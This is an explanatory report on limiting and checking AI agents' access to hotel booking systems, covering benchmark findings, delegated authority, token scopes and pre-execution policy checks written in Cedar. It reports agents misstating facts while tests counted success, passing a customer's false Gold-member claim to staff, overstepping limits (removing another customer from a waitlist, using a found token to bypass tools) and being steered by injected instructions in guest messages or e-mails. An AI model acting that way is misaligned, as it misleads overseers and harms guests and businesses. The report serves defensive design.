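Princeton also scores compliance separately, which measures rule-breaking more directly. *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* defines it as how often an agent violates constraints, including the policy. The most accurate agent succeeded on 83.1% of the clean tasks and scored 0.98 for compliance, so it apparently broke a constraint only about 2% of the time, much less often than it failed a task. The worst agents scored below 0.7 for compliance. With only 26 tasks, a handful of runs can move these figures, so the 2% is a rough estimate.

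Agents with similar accuracy can also differ widely in consistency. The leading agent scored 0.77 for getting the same outcome when it repeated a task, but another, with 78.5% accuracy, scored 0.50.

### Successes that hide violations

The database check can also miss broken rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), by researchers at the travel technology company Amadeus, examined runs that the test had counted as successes. Three models each attempted the airline and shop tasks four times, and GPT-5 judged every transcript against the policy.

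The judge looked for six kinds of violation. The agent could do something the policy forbids, misstate the policy to the customer, claim an action it did not take, give data that differ from what its tools returned, ignore the customer's stated wishes, or leave a question unanswered. Cao and colleagues call a run a "corrupt success" if its final result is correct but it contains at least one violation.

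| Model | Runs passed | Passed with no violation | Tasks passed in all four runs | The same, with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Across both businesses, between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained a violation. GPT-5 had the lowest share and Mistral-Large-3 the highest.

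A run counts as a success only if the final database matches the answer key, so if the key is right, the reservation is right too. This figure is therefore not the share of bookings that agents corrupt. Many of the violations were things the agent said. Of GPT-5's 32 flagged airline successes, 13 (about 11% of its successful runs) included a breach of policy in what the agent did or decided, such as offering compensation the customer was not entitled to or handing a customer to staff unnecessarily. Mistral-Large-3 made some forbidden changes and still passed, for instance by moving a flight from one New York airport to another, presumably because the answer key expected the same change. GPT-5's 60% is close to its earlier scores on the uncorrected tasks, which suggests that Cao and colleagues used those tasks.

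Some of the false statements would still be expensive. In one run, a customer agreed to pay $69, but Mistral-Large-3 charged $209. In another, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the right flight but told the customer it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. The model also switched to a gift card without asking after payment by certificate failed.

In GPT-5's worst case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the profile, which listed the membership as "regular", but then transferred the customer to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". The agent passed the test because it had changed nothing in the database. The colleague would probably have trusted the summary and paid the higher compensation.

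The study's main weakness is its judge, GPT-5, which graded its own transcripts as well as those of other models. Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 of its assessments and agreed with 89%. They also read all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the model. These checks catch false alarms but not violations the judge missed, so the true share could be higher. The study also gives every violation the same weight, so a slightly incomplete account of the policy counts as much as an overcharge.

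The simulator caused a few of the flagged cases. In one, the agent correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket, then offered a new booking, which the policy allows. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book anything. The test counted this as a success because its answer key specified no change to the database.

### Better models or smaller permissions?

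There is a good case for waiting for better models and writing clearer instructions. GPT-4o scored three times as high with the policy as without it, and the best agents in Princeton's assessment now break very few rules. The timing of instructions seems to matter too. SABER, which Cuadron and colleagues built, repeats the key rules just before each action that changes a record, asks the user to confirm the action, and trims old material from the conversation. It raised the airline score of one open model, Qwen3-Thinking, by 28% relative to its starting point, though the gains for a Claude model were below 10%. Because SABER combines three measures, it is hard to tell how much the reminders alone contributed.

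The opposing view is that an instruction is not a control, because it makes a forbidden action less likely but does not stop the action from running if the model generates it. GPT-4o mini's two runs of the same cancellation task, both under the same policy, illustrate this.

How much this matters depends on the number of requests. Suppose the invented hotel gets 50 requests a week for refunds that its rules forbid. An agent that refuses 98% of them pays out one forbidden refund a week. At 99.9%, it pays one about every 20 weeks, which a small hotel might accept, but a chain of 400 such hotels would still pay 20 a week. These figures assume that guests ask honestly. A guest who finds a wording that works can reuse it and tell others, as Tenable's test suggests, and the average refusal rate then doesn't predict the losses.

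For changes to records, the second view is more convincing. Checking the basic-economy rule takes only the ticket's class, the time of booking and a few other facts, most of them already in the reservation. If the cancellation tool had checked these itself, as happens in systems that enforce the airline policy in code, GPT-4o mini's forbidden call would have returned an error. A hotel that built similar checks into its tools would not need to know how often the model gets the rule wrong.

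Such checks would also leave most of the agent's work alone, because Cuadron and colleagues found that only 14% to 18% of an agent's steps change anything. They also found that these steps matter most. With Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. Part of that gap comes from the grading, because an extra change usually alters the final database and a lookup never does. The result is still relevant to hotels, which also care about the final state of their records.

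Smaller permissions do much less to prevent an agent from saying something false. No limit on tools would have stopped Kimi-K2-Thinking from giving the wrong departure time, because the booking was correct. If the invented hotel's agent wrongly tells the guest in room 212 that the extra night includes breakfast, the call to extend_stay is the same as it would be after a correct answer. To prevent mistakes like these, the hotel still depends mainly on a better model.

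## Whose authority should an agent act with?

Before a hotel can narrow an agent's permissions, it has to decide whose permissions the agent uses. The token attached to each request can belong to a piece of software, to the employee who asked for the change, or to an agent acting for that employee. The choice affects how much a wrong tool call can change and whether anyone can later find out who asked for it.

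### Three ways to connect an agent

Hotels have long linked their software through service accounts, which are logins that belong to programs. For example, Oracle tells developers that programs connect to its hotel systems through an "integration user" with its own username and password. An agent connected this way can do everything the account permits, no matter who is asking, and the account needs enough permissions for the most demanding request any user might make.

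In Apaleo, the hotel's account can own a connection of this kind, called an org-level app, which keeps working when staff leave or change jobs. But Apaleo says the app's token omits the field that normally identifies a user. From a log based on that token, hotel staff could see that the messaging agent cancelled a booking, but not who asked it to.

An agent can instead use the permissions of the employee who signs in. Apaleo's *OAuth 2.0* describes the process. The employee logs in, sees the permissions the app requests and agrees. The app receives a short-lived code and exchanges it for a token. With fine-grained apps, the type Apaleo recommends, the employee also chooses which properties to share, and can connect the app only if their role covers everything it requests. The PMS can then log changes under the employee's name. If the log contains only that name, it won't show whether the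 agent or the employee made a change.

The third option is to give the agent its own identity and have it act for a named user. A hotel could then suspend a misbehaving agent without locking out the employee it acts for. An OAuth standard called token exchange (RFC 8693) supports this arrangement. A program presents the user's token and receives a new one, which can name both the user and the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends that an agent's identity record also list its operator, its tools, and the limits and duration of its authority.

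| Arrangement | What the agent can do | What the log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Everything the account permits, whoever asks | The program |
| Signed-in user's permissions | What the user can do, within what the app requested | The user, and the app if the PMS logs it |
| Separate agent identity | What the hotel lets this agent do for this user | The user and the agent |

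A separate identity is the best of these options in principle, but the least settled in practice. In November 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards agency NIST, was still collecting comments on how to identify and authorise agents, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.

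### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with wide authority that acts for someone with little authority. The guest in room 212 of the invented hotel cannot log in to the PMS, but the agent that answers the guest's texts can. Suppose the managers gave that agent a reservation manager's permissions. In Apaleo, these include cancelling reservations, changing prices, processing refunds and booking outside availability restrictions, according to Apaleo's *Roles & Permissions Overview*.

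A guest writes that the duty manager has agreed to refund the first night. The model generates a call to issue_refund, and the connector passes it to the property management system (PMS). The PMS checks the agent's token, finds that it permits refunds, and pays the money. The check was done correctly, but it covered only the agent's permissions, and the request came from a guest, who has no right to issue refunds.

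Such a refund is also hard to spot afterwards. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies, covers the same problem. In the scenario that TechInformed summarises, someone with few privileges manipulates a trusted agent into doing what they could not do directly. The audit log may look legitimate because the action runs under the agent's identity. An accountant at the invented hotel would see what looks like an ordinary refund from the hotel's own agent.

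A guest who mistypes a reservation number can cause the same failure without lying.

### What the user, the agent and the task have in common

The usual remedy is to let the agent do only what the user may do, the agent may do and the task requires. In set notation:

effective permission = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's needs

Under the definition in *Delegation Rights* (2026), an agent may take only actions that are within the user's existing account privileges and that the user has authorised, so delegation adds no rights. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds the task as a third limit. It describes a grant as a part of the user's authority, handed over under stated conditions and bounded by the organisation's policy.

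Suppose the invented hotel removes change_rate, issue_refund and cancel_reservation from its guest agent and gives staff a second agent, which can read and extend reservations and change rates. The night auditor, who closes the day's accounts and runs the desk overnight, may read, extend, cancel and refund any reservation. The revenue manager, who sets prices, may change rates and read reservations. A guest may read, extend or cancel their own reservation.

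| Request | May the person do it? | May the agent do it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night auditor: extend 4417 by a night | Yes | Yes | The agent may extend 4417 |
| Night auditor: refund €40 on 4417 | Yes | No | The auditor must issue the refund personally |
| Revenue manager: cut Friday's price on one rate plan | Yes | Yes | The agent may change that price |
| Revenue manager: extend 4417 | No | Yes | Refused |
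| Guest in 212: extend 4417 | Yes | Yes | The agent may extend 4417 |
| Guest in 212: read 4418 | No | Yes | Refused |

A task limit matters most when both the person and the agent have permission to act. The night auditor and the staff agent may each extend any reservation in the hotel, so without a task limit, an extension meant for reservation 4417 but entered for 4471 would still go through. A task limit also matters when one person has several roles, which Apaleo allows. Without one, a clerk who also manages revenue would give the agent both sets of rights for every request.

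Working out which permissions a task needs is harder than looking up a role. An employee who types "sort out the late arrivals" has stated a goal, and the model has to infer which operations it requires. Surapani and colleagues call this a gap between intent and what a system can enforce. If the model also decides its own permissions, a misled model can request more than the task needs. It is safer to set the limit outside the model. For example, if the night auditor opens the agent from the page for reservation 4417, the program around the model can restrict the agent to that reservation before the model receives the request.

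The permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent carries it out. Zhou and Zhang point out that limiting permissions to those a plan requires is little help if a less intrusive plan would work. For example, an agent could add a night to a stay by amending the reservation, or by cancelling it and booking a longer one. Cancelling requires an extra permission and might lose the guest's room to someone else. An agent without permission to cancel has to amend the reservation instead.

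The same limits should hold when one agent passes work to another. According to Anthropic's directory, Claude already passes requests to AppFolio's Realm-X, where the user's AppFolio permissions govern all activity. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that an agent must pass on only the permissions that the delegated task requires. If the staff agent at the invented hotel asks a second agent to summarise Friday's arrivals, the second agent needs permission to read those reservations but not to change them.

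### Roles, attributes and relationships

The most familiar way for software to express these rights is role-based access control, in which permissions come from a person's role. It is easy to audit, but only as precise as the available roles. Apaleo offers only a fixed set of roles, while Mews lets its multi-property customers customise roles for one property or a whole portfolio.

Roles can be a poor fit for agents because one agent may answer a question, change a rate and then draft an e-mail. According to Auth0's *Access Control in the Era of AI Agents*, this can lead developers to grant one oversized role that covers every combination of tasks. Auth0 has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells identity software, but the invented hotel would also create an oversized role if it made its guest agent a reservation manager.

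Attribute-based access control also uses facts about the person, the record, the action or the circumstances. InHotel's *Governing AI Agent Access in Enterprise Hospitality* gives the example of a "hotel reader" role that permits reading hotel data, with a further check that the user is assigned to the particular hotel. The invented hotel could use attributes to limit refunds to €50, or to let the night auditor's agent extend stays only during the night shift. These checks need reliable facts, and a night-shift rule is useless if it takes the time from the conversation.

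Relationship-based access control grants permission based on links between people and records. For example, a guest may read reservation 4417 because they are a guest on it. Roles cannot express this neatly, because all guests have the same role but different reservations. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) represents delegations and resources as a graph, so that access can depend on the structure of the data. If a hotel gave a tour operator's agent access to a group booking, the agent could access the reservations in that group and would lose access to any that left it.

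Relationships alone cannot limit an amount of money. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) combines them with conditions in OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation engine that began at Auth0. In its example, an agent has a refund relationship to one order with a $50 limit, so the engine denies its attempt to refund $75. A hotel will probably need roles for staff, relationships for guests and attributes for amounts and times.

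### Limits by property, record and field

A role defines what someone may do, but a hotel also has to decide where they may do it. The broadest useful limit is the property. Apaleo's fine-grained apps can have access to all properties or selected ones, and a request about any other property returns a 403 error. Its older-style scope apps cover the whole account. Apaleo's *Review the consent screen* explains that "all properties" includes future ones. With this option, an agent connected to two hotels today could get access to a third that the owner buys next year.

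Separating one guest's data from another's requires a limit on individual records, or rows, which a property limit does not provide. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also recommends limits at this level. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked classes in an Australian gym's system further ahead than the rules allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list. ASD (2026) treats the case as an example of an agent achieving its user's goal in a way the user never approved, and adds that the agent could not undo the removal. The gym's system also seems to have let one customer's software alter another customer's entry. A record limit would have blocked the removal regardless of what the agent was trying to do.

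Permissions can also apply to individual fields within a record. In Tenable's test, a limit on writing to the price field would have protected the price. Limits on reading matter too. The agent can tell a guest about breakfast without receiving the card details on file, so read_reservation should leave them out of its result so that the model cannot reveal them.

Apaleo's documented permissions cover which operations are allowed at which properties. They do not by themselves limit an agent to reservation 4417 or to that reservation's departure date. A hotel that wants those limits has to build them into the connector or into a check that runs before it.

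### Why a reservation number is not enough

Guests usually have no PMS login, so a guest-facing agent cannot inherit their permissions. It connects with the hotel's own token, and the hotel must determine which reservation each guest may access. The easiest method is to ask for the reservation number, but Tenable's test showed that this can easily expose other customers' records.

An agent can use a booking number typed into a chat to identify which record the guest means, but the number does not establish that the guest has any right to that record. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that information can help an agent choose within its existing authority without giving it more. For example, a guest with two bookings can use a number to say which one to extend, but a stranger who types the same number should get nothing.

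The hotel therefore needs to verify the guest before it looks at the request. It could ask guests to sign in to a guest account, or send a one-time code to the phone number or e-mail address already on the booking. The program around the model, not the model, should check the code and store the result. Otherwise a guest could simply write "I have already been verified". Models sometimes accept such claims, as GPT-5 did with the airline customer who falsely claimed Gold membership.

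Once the guest in room 212 has entered the right code, the program links the conversation to reservation 4417. The simplest design leaves the reservation number out of the inputs to the guest agent's tools. The model generates a call to extend the stay until Saturday, and the program fills in 4417. The model can't enter 4471 by mistake, and nothing written in the chat can direct the call to another booking. If a guest has several reservations, the program can accept a number from the model but refuse any that is not on the guest's list.

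Verifying a person's identity does not establish what they are allowed to change. If a company booked and paid for the room, the guest can prove who they are but may have no right to add a night to the company's bill. Surapani and colleagues similarly point out that OpenID Connect, a standard for signing people in, establishes who the user is but not what an agent may do for them. The hotel still has to record whether each person is the guest, the booker or the payer, and what each may change.

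The link must also hold all the way to the actual change. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that lets an agent send one summary to one recipient, which a system then converts into a general permission to send mail. The mail service can check that permission correctly and still deliver the summary to the wrong person. In the same way, "this guest may extend 4417" can become a token with the scope "reservations.manage", which covers every reservation at the hotel. The component that holds the more precise rule must therefore check the call before it reaches the PMS. InHotel likewise advises checking each request against the limits in its token, regardless of the prompt.

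### How Apaleo and Yardi do it

For staff, the main vendors have the agent inherit the permissions of the employee using it. Apaleo has added two roles, MCP Read and MCP Manage, which a hotel assigns per employee and per property. Apaleo says changes to these roles apply to the connector immediately. According to its Apaleo store listing, the connector also applies existing roles, so the AI "only sees what each user is allowed to see". Presumably, then, a housekeeper with MCP Manage still can't change room rates through the AI if their existing role doesn't allow it.

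MCP Read is useful because it can give an agent fewer permissions than its user. A reservation manager could cancel bookings in the PMS while the assistant could only look them up. MCP Manage gives much coarser control and does not appear to offer a way to let an assistant extend stays but not issue refunds if its user may do both.

Yardi's connector signs users in through Yardi, so data access "automatically follows existing user permissions" (Yardi). The announcement doesn't describe a comparable pair of roles. The help page of V7, a company whose AI product uses the connector, says that if an agent gets empty results, the signed-in user probably cannot see the data either, and that reconnecting will not widen the permissions. The agent inherits the user's permissions to change data as well as read it. The connector's tools include marking work orders complete, so Claude can presumably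 close repairs if the signed-in employee is allowed to.

These arrangements depend on each person using their own connection. If colleagues share one, it becomes a service account in practice, and changes appear under the name of whoever signed in first. Apaleo's UI integrations, which add a third party's screens to the PMS, are similar. An account administrator installs the integration, and its requests use that administrator's token. An agent built this way could act for a junior clerk with administrator rights, within the limits of the app.

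Old connections also need attention, because a hotel cannot remove an Apaleo user whose account is linked to an app. Apaleo advises changing that user to the Housekeeping role, which keeps the connection but limits its access. The role still allows a user to mark rooms as out of service, so the remaining permissions could still cause some harm.

### Are a person's full rights too wide for an agent?

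An agent that inherits its user's permissions needs no new permission system, and employees cannot use it to get around the limits of their jobs. When the hotel changes someone's role, the agent's access changes too, although sometimes with a delay. Apaleo, for example, checks user apps when they connect and when they renew a token, but only some of its interfaces check the user's access on every request.

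Auth0 lists giving an agent all of its user's permissions as a mistake to avoid, because users intend to use those permissions selectively. A reservation manager can cancel any booking because a few guests a day need a cancellation. The hotel relies on the manager to notice an odd request and to stop after the first mistake. An agent with the same permission might cancel 30 bookings before the manager has finished reading the first result.

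An outsider can also mislead an agent through material an employee asks it to read. ASD gives the example of a phishing e-mail whose hidden instructions cause an e-mail-monitoring agent to download malware. In the invented hotel, the reservation manager might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's guest e-mails, one of which contains instructions to cancel reservation 4471. The manager and the agent both have permission to cancel it, so the cancellation is ruled out only because the task was to summarise.

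The employee's original consent offers little protection here. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that OAuth records consent once, when the user connects the agent, but the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. Apaleo partly addresses this by promising a preview before every change, so the safety of wide permissions depends on how carefully people read the previews.

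An employee's rights are a good upper limit for an agent, but usually too much to give it by default. Most staff who want occupancy figures or a list of arrivals need only MCP Read. For those who need an agent to make changes, CloudBees' *Secure your MCP connection* recommends signing in with an account that has only the access the agent needs. CloudBees is a software-development company whose connector also inherits permissions. A hotel could create a second account for the revenue manager's assistant, with rights to change rates but not to refund guests. Each person's assistant should have its own account, because a shared one would again hide who asked for a change.

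Narrower accounts take time to set up, and Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy governance drives people to connect agents without telling anyone, using shared keys or their own logins. If a hotel takes two weeks to approve an assistant, front desk staff may connect one before the approval arrives.

### Tokens that last for one task

A token that expires limits how long a mistake or theft can continue. If the token at PocketOS had been valid only for the few minutes needed to add a domain, it would have expired before the agent found it. Apaleo's example access token lasts one hour. The app can also receive a long-lived refresh token to obtain new access tokens, so the hotel has to protect that too. Auth0 recommends keeping the refresh token with a separate program, which gives the agent's software a new access token for each task and never shows any token to the model.

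Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) bases its rules for connectors reached over the web on OAuth 2.1. The client first contacts the connector without a token and gets a 401 error, which should list the scopes it needs. The user then signs in and grants permission, and the client receives a token for that connector. The client must name the connector when it requests permission and again when it requests the token, using a standard called Resource Indicators (RFC 8707). The connector must reject tokens issued for anything else.

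A connector also must not pass the client's token on to another system. It must use a separate token to call the PMS behind it, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). This stops a token meant for one service from working everywhere, but the second token can have wider permissions than the first. A connector that accepts a clerk's narrow token and then calls the PMS with an administrator's token is a confused deputy.

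The specification encourages clients to start with few scopes and add more when needed, which is called step-up authorisation. If an agent with read access tries to change a reservation, the connector should return a 403 error naming the missing scope, and the client can ask the user to approve it. The client requests the old scopes along with the new ones so that earlier work does not stop. Over a long session, an agent can accumulate nearly every permission its user has unless the developer makes it drop the added scopes after each task.

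Authorisation is optional in MCP. These rules also do not apply to connectors that run on the user's own computer and exchange messages directly with the client. These connectors should take their credentials from the computer's environment, which may contain the kind of old, powerful token that caused trouble at PocketOS.

Employers can also make this decision for their users. The July 2026 version of MCP made Enterprise-Managed Authorization an official extension. According to Descope, which sells login software, the extension lets a company use its identity provider (the system that manages staff logins) to control which clients may reach which connectors for which users, without a separate consent screen. This would make it easier for a hotel chain to block an unapproved assistant, but employees would lose a chance to notice when an app requests too much access.

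Two further standards can limit a token more closely to a task. With token exchange, a system can swap a broad token for a narrower one before the agent starts work. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can specify a single transaction, such as a €40 refund on reservation 4417, whereas an ordinary scope would cover refunds in general. Auth0 suggests issuing such a token only after the system has checked the amount and the agent's relationship to the record.

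A token's short lifetime offers little protection while the agent is working. If a guest misleads the model during the five minutes a refund token is valid, the refund still goes through unless the token or the receiving system limits the amount and the reservation. Limits written into the token work only if some program checks them. A PMS that checks only general permissions would accept a token for a €40 refund as permission for any refund, so the hotel has to check the proposed call against the token's amount and reservation before sending it.

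## How does a pre-execution check decide on a tool call?

A pre-execution check runs after the model generates a tool call and before the property management system acts on it. It tests the call against the hotel's limits, such as a maximum refund.

Suppose the owner of the invented hotel buys a second hotel and gives the front desk staff at both an agent that can issue refunds. The air conditioning in room 212 fails, and a clerk asks the agent to refund €120 on reservation 4417. A complete check handles the call in eight steps:

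1. It intercepts the call to issue_refund, so nothing has reached the PMS yet.
2. It identifies the caller from the clerk's token, which belongs to a front desk employee of the first hotel.
3. It validates the arguments. The reservation number must have the right format, and the amount must be a positive number of euros.
4. It fetches trusted facts about the reservation from the PMS, such as which hotel it belongs to and who paid.
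5. It evaluates the hotel's policy using the caller, the arguments and the facts.
6. It returns one of three decisions: allow the call, deny it, or hold it for a person.
7. If the decision is to allow, it passes the call to the connector, which asks the PMS to make the refund.
8. It records the request, the facts, the decision and the PMS's response.

The check must not rely on the model for the caller's identity or the facts about the reservation. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which the platform attaches the agent's identity to each call, separately from the arguments the model writes. If the model could fill in the role, anyone who misled it could make it write "manager". The check also has to look up again whether the guest has paid for the room, because the model may copy that fact wrongly from earlier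 in the conversation or accept a false correction.

### Why the check sits outside the model

If the agent checked its own calls, a model that had misread a request would also judge the resulting call. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, argues that a secure design must treat the model as an untrusted actor, because it can hallucinate harmful actions and does not reliably separate commands from data. A check outside the model tests a refund call's reservation number and amount in the same way whether the call resulted from a typing error, a guest's lie or a hallucination.

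Millstone and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They gave agents 71 tasks in imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work and support requests. The agents ran on four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some agents had no rules about handling data, some had six written rules, and some had those rules plus an outside check.

The written rules mainly reduced how often the agents disclosed protected values. The share of runs whose final answer revealed an exact protected value fell from 27.5% to 3.7%, but the share with a forbidden change to a record fell only from 8.1% to 5.5%. With the pre-execution check, no run included a forbidden change.

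Millstone and colleagues also tried having a second model review the agent's messages. In 58.6% of those runs, protected data still reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden change went through. The second model reviewed only what the agent wrote after its tools had run, so it could not stop an action such as a refund.

The outside check reduced the share of runs that fulfilled the task from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of this drop was intended, because the policy was supposed to deny or hold 12 of the 71 tasks. Only five tasks involved calls that the policy should have left alone, too few to show how often such a check obstructs ordinary work. The imitation systems were simpler than a live PMS. The researchers work for Redpanda, a data company that runs a fuller version of the check in production.

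Some protected information leaked even though the check worked as designed. In four of 1,065 runs, the agent worked out a hidden e-mail address from a visible name and the usual format of the company's addresses. In another run, it searched the hidden address field for different words and saw how many matches there were. At the invented hotel, an agent that can't see guests' e-mail addresses could run the same kind of search if its search tool accepts e-mail addresses as search terms.

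### Covering every route, and refusing when in doubt

Complete mediation is the security principle that a system should check every access when it happens. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents by deciding on each tool call separately, instead of trusting a broad permission granted at the start. A check can only stop the calls that reach it. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found to bypass its host's tools, so a hotel should keep the PMS token behind the check, where the agent cannot read it.

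A vendor's check may cover less than its overview suggests. AWS's overview of Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore says the product intercepts all agent traffic through its gateway, but AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* explains that the policy applies only to MCP tools. The gateway always allows MCP requests for prompts (ready-made instructions) and resources (data that a connector offers for reading). If a connector offered the hotel's arrivals list as a resource, any agent with access to the gateway could read it regardless of the policy.

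The check must also deny a call when it cannot reach a decision. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport (OAP), an open specification for such checks. OAP denies a call if the agent's credential has expired, no policy covers the requested operation, or the checking service is unavailable. An operator can let calls through during an outage while developing or migrating a system, but the log then records the exception.

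The drawback of refusing by default is that if the invented hotel's check fails on a Saturday evening, the agent can't issue refunds until someone repairs it. That is tolerable because a clerk can still issue them in the PMS. A guest who texts at 3 a.m. asking for an extension is worse off, because the agent can't help, but a missed extension is usually easier to fix than a wrong cancellation.

AgentCore has a log-only mode, which records what the policy would have decided but lets every call through. AWS recommends starting in this mode to find mistakes in the rules. Until someone switches to enforcement, the hotel still pays refunds that the log records as denied.

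### Where to put the check

| Location | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent framework, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls | The conversation, calls to connectors, and built-in tools such as running commands | Agents that use other software, and requests sent directly to the PMS |
| At a gateway in front of the connector | Calls from every agent that uses the connector, the caller's token, and the data coming back | The agent's built-in tools, other routes to the PMS, and usually the conversation |
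| Inside the PMS | Every change by any route, and the current state of the record | The conversation, the task, and often whether a person or an agent made the request |

A check in the agent framework is the easiest for a developer to add. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that takes two lines of code. It pauses the agent whenever the model generates a tool call and waits for a decision from a separate server. The researchers say it cannot stop a request that bypasses the software it modifies. A framework check can still cover actions that a gateway cannot. For example, Uchibeke lists a hook in Cursor that runs before each shell command, the route the PocketOS agent used. However, a check there has to recognise a deletion in free text, which is harder than testing a named tool with labelled arguments.

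A gateway suits a hotel whose staff use several assistants, including ones the hotel didn't build. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers its check either as a code library that developers add to an agent or as a gateway, in this case a proxy that relays the agent's traffic. Users can put the proxy in front of an existing agent without changing the agent, but only the library also covers tools built into the agent.

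A gateway can also remove card numbers and other private fields from a response before the model reads it, but to do this reliably, it has to know the response's structure. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 100 popular open-source MCP servers, in which only 234 of 1,856 tools declared the structure of their output. For most connectors, someone would have to write a description of that structure and keep it up to date.

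Only a check in the PMS can cover changes made by every route, including those made by staff and other software. But as Millstone and colleagues point out, PMS permissions do not determine what a particular agent should do for a particular task. The hotel also depends on its vendor to add rules. If the PMS has no rule about agency-paid bookings, for example, the hotel cannot add one itself.

For most hotels, a gateway is probably the best place to enforce house rules, backed by a PMS role with limited permissions in case the gateway fails. A framework check becomes important when the agent can run commands.

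### Cedar, the language of the rules

AWS made its check generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. The check is not specific to hotels, but its refund rules would work the same way in a hotel. Developers write the rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for permissions, or have AWS generate them from plain English.

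When a tool call arrives, the gateway turns it into a question with four parts, which AWS's *Policy Overview* sets out:

- The principal is the user, whom the gateway identifies from the token. It attaches other details from the token, such as a role, to the user as tags.
- The action is the tool, such as issue_refund.
- The resource is the gateway itself, not the reservation.
- The context contains the arguments of the call, such as the reservation number and the amount.

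A Cedar rule either permits or forbids the calls that match it. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, Cedar denies a call if any forbid rule matches and allows it if only permit rules match. If no rule matches, Cedar denies the call, a convention known as default deny. Cedar evaluates each rule independently, so the order of the rules makes no difference.

Suppose the invented hotels have two rules about refunds. Front desk staff may refund less than €200 on bookings at their own property. Nobody may use the agent to refund a booking that a travel agency paid for, because the money may belong to the agency and not to the guest. In Cedar, the rules could look like this:

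```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"HotelPMS___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<hotel gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "front-desk" &&
  principal.hasTag("property") &&
  context.input has property &&
  principal.getTag("property") == context.input.property &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
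  context.input.amount < 200
};

forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"HotelPMS___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<hotel gateway>"
)
when {
  context.input has payer &&
  context.input.payer == "agency"
};
```

The symbol && means "and". The amounts here are in whole euros for simplicity. Cedar has no floating-point numbers, the usual way for programs to store fractions, so a real hotel would write amounts in cents or use Cedar's decimal type.

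It is easy to forget to check that a refund amount is above zero. AWS's sample refund rule checks only that the amount is below 500, so minus 1,000 would pass. Another part of the system may reject a negative refund, but a PMS that accepted one might charge the guest. The sample's description also gives the limit as "$500 or less", but the code refuses a refund of exactly $500.

### Three refunds at the invented hotel

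A clerk at the first hotel asks the agent for three refunds on bookings there.

| Refund | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €120, guest paid | Matches | Does not match | Allow |
| €250, guest paid | Does not match, because the amount is too high | Does not match | Deny by default |
| €120, agency paid | Matches | Matches | Deny, because a forbid rule matches |

A new permit rule can reverse one of these denials but not the other. If the managers later permit duty managers to refund up to €500, a duty manager's agent can make the €250 refund. The agency refund would stay blocked whatever permit rules they added, because a matching forbid rule overrides any permit rule. The managers would have to change the forbid rule to allow it. A clerk at the second hotel who asked for the €120 refund on reservation 4417 would also be denied by default, because the clerk and the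 reservation belong to different properties.

To apply these rules, the gateway needs the property and the payer, but the clerk's request contains neither and Cedar cannot look them up. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS tutorial, shows how to supply them with an interceptor, a small program that the gateway runs before it evaluates the rules. At the invented hotel, the interceptor would read reservation 4417 from the PMS and add its property and payer to the call. The interceptor must overwrite any values already in those fields, because a misled model could have written that the guest had paid.

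The lookup can also fail. A missing property is harmless, because the permit rule then doesn't match and the answer is deny. A missing payer is dangerous, because the forbid rule doesn't match either and a €120 agency refund goes through. The hotel can avoid this by reversing the condition, so that the rule forbids every refund unless the payer is present and is the guest:

```
unless {
  context.input has payer &&
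  context.input.payer == "guest"
};
```

The AWS tutorial has a similar weakness. Its interceptor looks up each user's region so that a forbid rule can stop EU users from reading individual insurance claims. A user with no region on file gets the value "UNKNOWN", which is not "EU", so the rule as described would not block them.

The tutorial also begins with a rule that permits every signed-in user to call every tool, and then forbids particular calls. This is convenient but cancels the benefit of default deny. If the PMS vendor added a tool for deleting rate plans, the agent could use it as soon as it appeared on the gateway. A hotel should write permit rules for the tools it has considered and leave everything else to the default. Broad rules are better suited to blocking calls. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a forbid rule with no conditions, which shuts off every tool call in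 an emergency.

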